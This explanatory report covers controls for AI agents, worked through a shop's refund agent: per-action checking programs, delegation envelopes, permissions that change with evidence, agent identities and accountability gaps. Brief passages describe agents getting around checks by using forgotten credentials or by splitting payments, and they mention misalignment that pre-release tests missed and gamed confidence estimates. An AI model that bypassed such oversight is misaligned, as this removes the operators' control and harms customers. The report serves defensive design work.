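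These counts depend on the judgement of company staff, who did the matching by hand and describe it as tentative. The company also sells AI audits. A framework counts if it has a single close match, so the total doesn't show how well any framework covers agents. The 18 frameworks also don't include IMDA's framework or NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which contain many of the controls an agent needs.

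Chu's survey sorts 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 into 28 combinations of seven parts of an agent system and four threat timescales. Some papers fit more than one combination, so there are 144 assignments. Slow threats to groups of agents, to the supply chain for tools, and to governance account for six of the 28 combinations but only nine of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%. Seven combinations had no published defence, although researchers had documented attacks in three of them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests slow threats.

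This suggests that researchers have paid least attention to some threats that a pre-launch rating is also likely to miss, such as a tool supplier that turns malicious months later. But Chu sorted the papers alone, and doesn't claim that any count is more precise than plus or minus one paper. Chu also included 26 recent papers under looser rules because they covered neglected areas, which probably makes the shortage look smaller than it is. The survey leaves out most unpublished industry work, so companies may use defences that it doesn't count. Its claim that the neglected area contains the most severe threats is hard to establish by counting papers.

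*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven laws and policy documents with technical documentation from six AI developers. It argues, without measuring it, that NIST's approach of "test, evaluation, verification, and validation" breaks down for agents, because testers traditionally compare an output with a known right answer, while an agent may take a different series of steps each time. It objects similarly to the EU's AI Act, because a provider has to state a system's intended purpose in advance but can't foresee each step an agent will take.

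Testing works for agents, but a good result covers only the kinds of situation that someone thought to test. A tester can run an agent many times and count how often it does something harmful, as Anthropic did when it recreated the incidents. NIST also wants organisations to keep testing and monitoring systems in use. But Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its scope.

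For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work would most improve AI security. Frameworks for what agents may do when they interact with outside systems ranked third in importance. A risk management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. The rankings show what these experts want, but they aren't evidence of how much existing frameworks leave out. Some authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

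### What existing controls already cover

Much of the agencies' guidance applies older security rules to agents. The agencies list ten technical measures under their first practice and cite existing security guidance for nine of them. The exception is the advice to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, presumably because ordinary software doesn't need such instructions.

Requirements for least privilege, logging and the ability to shut a system down already apply to agents, even when the documents that set them never mention agents. Anthropic's partner could have prevented the four incidents without a new kind of control, by checking that internet access was off.

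General wording also lasts longer than detailed wording, as with NIST's AI framework. Chu notes that surveys of agent security that stop in 2023 or 2024 predate the known vulnerabilities in MCP, a common way of connecting agents to tools. A 2023 baseline that listed approved connection methods would have needed rewriting to include MCP, while a least-privilege rule would already cover MCP tools.

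For the shop, least privilege would prevent the gift card workaround, because refunds don't require access to gift cards. It would also limit what the chatbot can ask the refund agent to do. It would do less to prevent 400 wrong refunds of $200, because each of those payments is within the permissions the agent needs for its job.

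## Turning a tier into rules checked at each action

To stop wrong refunds that the agent has permission to pay, the shop needs to check each payment before it goes out. A tier's requirements are often too vague for this. Suppose the shop's top tier required "human approval for irreversible actions". No software could apply that rule as written, because it doesn't specify which actions are irreversible, who may approve them or what happens if nobody answers.

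### From a requirement to a check

The shop first has to replace "irreversible" with a list of specific actions. If it listed every payment and email, it would have to approve nearly everything the agent does, so it might list only refunds that bring the total refunded on one order above $200.

It then puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. The agent can propose a payment, but only the program can send it to the payment provider. For each proposal, the program takes four steps:

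1. Classify the action, using the tool and the values the agent has entered rather than the agent's own description of what it is doing.
2. Look up the agent's permissions and the running totals, such as earlier refunds on the same order.
3. Allow the action, ask an employee, refuse it, or stop the agent altogether.
4. Record the proposal, the totals, the rule that applied, the decision and the name of anyone who approved it.

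The shop's rules for the third step might be:

| What the program finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refunds on the order would total $200 or less | Allow |
| Refunds on the order would total more than $200 | Ask |
| The action is a change of bank details, or uses a tool that isn't on the shop's list | Refuse |
| The payment would take the day's refunds above $30,000 | Stop the agent |

If more than one rule applies, the strictest one takes precedence. The first three decisions resemble the autonomous, advisory and prohibited tiers in the Agentic Delegation Policy by Arora and colleagues.

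Suppose the agent proposes a $150 refund on an order that has already had a $100 refund. The new payment is below the $200 ceiling, but it would bring the order's refunds to $250, so the program holds the payment for an employee. The same rule catches a $600 claim split into three $200 payments, because the second payment takes the order over the limit. If two payments for one order arrive together, the program has to count the first before it checks the second, or both could get through.

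### Which requirements can become checks

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a method for deciding which requirements belong in a program like this. His method has five steps:

1. Take an objective from a standard or a company policy.
2. Rewrite it as a rule with seven parts.
3. Judge how well software could enforce the rule while the agent runs.
4. Assign it to one or more layers: the organisation's objectives, the system's design, run-time checks, or later review and monitoring.
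5. Confirm that the rule names the evidence it will produce and the person who owns it.

The seven parts of the shop's approval rule might be:

| Part | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The refund agent |
| Action | Pay a refund |
| What it affects | The shop's payment account |
| Condition | Refunds on the order would total more than $200 |
| Decision | Ask an employee |
| Evidence | The approver's name, the time and the amount |
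| Owner | The shop's manager |

A rule is a good candidate for a run-time check if someone has to prevent the harm in advance, a mistake would be hard to undo, and software can observe everything the rule depends on. The rule should also be precise, need little social or ethical judgement, and leave a clear record. Koch applies these criteria to an agent that buys supplies for a company:

| Requirement | Suitable for a run-time check? | Where Koch puts it |
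|---|---|---|
| Orders go only to approved vendors | High | Design and run-time check |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Run-time check |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design and run-time check |
| The ranking of suppliers is fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design, audits and human review of exceptions |
| Someone can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Run-time records and later review |

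Koch also doubts that software can safely enforce rules about proportionality, human acceptability or effects on society, because people have to judge these things in context. The shop would have the same difficulty with a rule that the agent must treat customers fairly. It can't tell from a single refused claim whether the agent turns down people with poor English more often than others, but it might be able to tell from an audit of a month's claims.

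The method depends on good design, because checks work best when the agent already has few tools and narrow permissions. Koch describes his paper as a position and a method, and he ran no experiment. He doesn't weight his criteria, so two assessors could place a borderline rule in different layers.

Koch cites ToolSafe, which tested checks on individual actions. When agents were under attack, the checks reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improved completion of harmless tasks by roughly 10%, but about a third of the harmful calls still got through.

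### Delegation envelopes

Software can look up the size of a payment, but it can only estimate whether a customer who writes "it never came" is reporting a lost parcel. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) allows for this kind of uncertainty. It defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. An agent may take these actions by itself, but it must ask at the envelope's boundary and escalate or do nothing outside it.

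An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

- Task: it is what the person actually asked for.
- Evidence: it rests on current, permitted sources.
- Method: it follows the approved procedure.
- Authority: the agent's role allows it.

In one example, an agent that rebooks business travel may reserve a new fare if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200. If the trip falls outside those limits, the agent needs approval to buy the ticket.

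When some of the conditions are uncertain, Armesto and Kolb use a probability:

allow action *a* if P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(*a*))

R(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent therefore needs to be at least as sure about a serious action as about a trivial one.

Armesto and Kolb give no values for α. The shop could set it by comparing the cost of asking with the expected loss from not asking. Suppose an employee's check costs $3 in time and always catches a wrong refund. If *p* is the probability that all four conditions hold, a check pays for itself when (1 − *p*) × refund is more than $3. The threshold is therefore:

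α = 1 − $3 ÷ refund

Suppose the agent proposes two refunds, one of $30 and one of $180. For each, there is a 1% chance that it misread the complaint and a 5% chance that the delivery record is out of date. The other two conditions, method and authority, are certain to hold. The chance that all four hold is at least 94%, because the chance that any fails is at most 6%, the sum of the two error chances.

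| | $30 refund | $180 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that all four conditions hold | 94% | 94% |
| Threshold | 90% | 98.3% |
| Expected loss if the agent simply pays | $1.80 | $10.80 |
| Decision | Allow | Ask |

A fixed $200 ceiling would have allowed both refunds. But if the employee caught wrong refunds only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, checking the $180 refund would cost $3 and save only about $1.50. It would be better to get a current delivery record, which would raise the probability to 99% and let the agent pay without asking. Armesto and Kolb likewise recommend getting better evidence when evidence is the weak point, instead of having the model think for longer.

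The probability is the hardest number to get. If the model estimates it, the estimate may be overconfident, and Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed. The shop could audit a sample of refunds that the model rated 94% likely to be correct and see whether about six in a hundred were wrong.

So far the envelope is only a design. Armesto and Kolb propose a benchmark but have not run it, and they report no new data. The benchmark would change one condition at a time, for instance by replacing the current travel policy with an old one, and count how often an agent acted without authority and how often it asked unnecessarily. Both counts matter because an agent that asked about everything would never act without authority but would be useless.

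### Permissions that change with the evidence

A limit that made sense when the shop tested its agent may not make sense after the vendor changes the model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, describes a system called ACCA that adjusts an agent's permissions as the evidence about it changes. The person or organisation responsible for the agent first sets a ceiling. Software then works out what the agent may do at the moment:

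1. It keeps only evidence that is still valid and that applies to current conditions.
2. It works out which claims this evidence supports, such as "the agent applies the returns policy correctly".
3. It uses the organisation's policy to turn those claims into permissions, which can never exceed the ceiling.

Suppose the shop sets a ceiling of $200 and tests the agent in October. In November the vendor replaces the model. The October results are still accurate for the old model, but they no longer support the claim. The agent's limit might fall to $50 until the shop repeats the tests, then return to $200. The limit couldn't go above $200, however good the new results were, unless the shop raised the ceiling.

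An agent's permissions can also shrink even when the agent hasn't changed. The paper's example is a trading agent whose tests assumed a calm market. If the market becomes chaotic, ACCA can lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict the agent to recommendations. An agent's changes to its own prompts or memory can trigger a new assessment too.

Permissions can change after an action is authorised but before it is carried out, so ACCA numbers each version of an agent's permissions and attaches the number to every authorisation. Suppose the program authorises a $180 refund at 3 pm under version 41 and queues it for the nightly payment run. At 4 pm the limit falls to $50, which creates version 42. When the payment run reaches the refund, the payment software rejects it because its authorisation is out of date. This works only if the software checks the number when the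 money leaves, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how the payment system completes a transaction.

ACCA has some test results, unlike the proposals by Koch and by Armesto and Kolb. In scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, its software worked as designed: it denied actions by default, reduced and restored an agent's permissions, and rejected outdated orders. These tests don't show that the mechanism prevents losses in a real market or that it would work for refunds.

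ACCA also depends on someone declaring what the evidence relies on and on the software receiving information about any changes. If the vendor replaced the model without telling anyone, the October tests might still appear to apply. A false alarm could also lower the limit to $50 and suddenly send hundreds of refunds a day to employees.

### An identity for the agent

These checks work properly only if the software can identify which agent is acting. If the refund agent logs in with the manager's password, the software will apply the manager's limits and put the manager's name in the log.

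NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people are already sharing their own passwords with agents. Like IMDA, NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. The post also criticises long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

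Under existing standards, an organisation can instead issue an agent a token, a digital pass that expires quickly and works only for certain purposes. With one such standard, Rich Authorization Requests, a token could in principle permit one refund of up to $180 on one order instead of giving access to all payments. Another standard, DPoP, ties a token to its proper holder, which makes a stolen one much less useful. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

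NIST's work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply such standards to agents. They asked for help with several problems that run-time checks would need to solve:

- How can an organisation set least privilege for an agent when it can't fully predict which actions the agent will need?
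- Can permissions change automatically when an agent gets new tools or data?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action?
- How can an organisation make logs tamper-proof and link each action to the person who authorised it?

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST published another blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and plans a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratory. Until then, the project has no experimental results on agents. It initially covers agents inside an organisation, so it wouldn't help the shop identify a customer's shopping assistant.

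### Where the checks can fail

The program may misclassify an action, such as an email that looks routine but promises the customer money. A fixed rule can check the recipient but can't reliably interpret the promise, so the shop would need an AI model to read each message. In WebGuard, another test that Koch cites, leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Those models date from before April 2026, and newer ones may do better. Treating every unclear action as high-risk would be safer but would produce more requests for approval.

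Running totals help limit harm that builds up over many steps, but only if someone has thought of the right total to track. With a $30,000 daily cap, an agent that misread the returns policy could still pay 150 wrong refunds of $200 before the program stopped it. The shop should also count refunds for the whole business instead of per agent, or adding a second agent would double the cap. Armesto and Kolb add rules for whole sequences, such as one that stops the same person from both drafting and approving a payment. The shop could similarly block an email to one customer if the agent had just read another customer's record, but someone still has to anticipate each harmful sequence.

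If the program requested approval too often, employees would go back to approving without reading. Reviewing 100 refunds a day at 72 seconds each would take an employee two hours. NIST compares the danger to attacks in which criminals send login requests until a tired user accepts one. Its blog post mentions a partial remedy, which is to have a person approve a plan for the agent's actions in advance. The shop could also limit daily requests and treat a full queue as a sign that its rules need work. Refunds over the daily limit should wait, since approving them automatically would skip the human check.

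Actions outside the checked tools are more serious, because the program can't stop what doesn't pass through it. If the agent can also run code or browse the web, it might find an old password and log in to the payment provider's website. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or use forgotten credentials. The shop can reduce this risk with two design measures that a run-time check can't replace, which are blocking other network connections and having the provider accept payments only from the checking program.

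A check on tool calls also misses cases where the agent should have acted but didn't. If the agent refuses a valid claim, it never proposes a payment, so the check has nothing to examine. The customer may be the only person who notices the mistake.

### When nobody has to answer for the record

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe what they call the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because people don't have to watch each step, but holding anyone accountable then depends more on permissions, records, checkpoints, and ways to repair mistakes and challenge decisions.

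To see which of these are publicly documented, they examined 63 items, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They counted how many clearly described each function:

| Function | Items that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| How the agent's access to tools works | 40 |
| Records of what the agent does | 37 |
| Where checkpoints are placed | 6 |
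| Whether whoever checks the result is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How someone can challenge an action | 1 |

The counts cover only public material, so companies may have recovery and complaints procedures that they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources rich in technical detail, not a representative sample. Researchers writing about a coding agent have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, someone relying on these sources to build an agent would learn much more about recording its actions than about correcting them.

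Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log provides evidence but does not by itself make anyone accountable. Accountability also requires someone who can question the decision, judge it and require a correction. They suggest following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, record, checkpoint, validation, recovery and challenge. A gap at any stage can leave a mistake in place even if the other stages work.

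Suppose the refund agent refuses a valid $150 claim because it has misread a delivery date. The shop has given it permission to decide, and the log contains the date, the rule applied and the refusal, so an engineer could reconstruct the mistake in minutes. But if the email to the customer has no reference number and replies go back to the same agent, nobody who can correct the mistake will hear about it. Asking the agent to explain its decision may not help, because it could confidently repeat the misreading.

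Different people also need different parts of the record. An engineer needs every tool call, while the customer needs the reason for the refusal, the name of whoever is responsible and a way to object. Giving the customer the full log could expose other people's data without making an appeal any easier.

Koch's requirement that every rule have an owner addresses part of this problem. For the refund agent, the shop could put a reference number in every refusal, send objections to a named employee who hasn't relied on the agent's summary, and let that employee pay the claim. It should also set a deadline for a reply, because otherwise the owner could leave objections unanswered.
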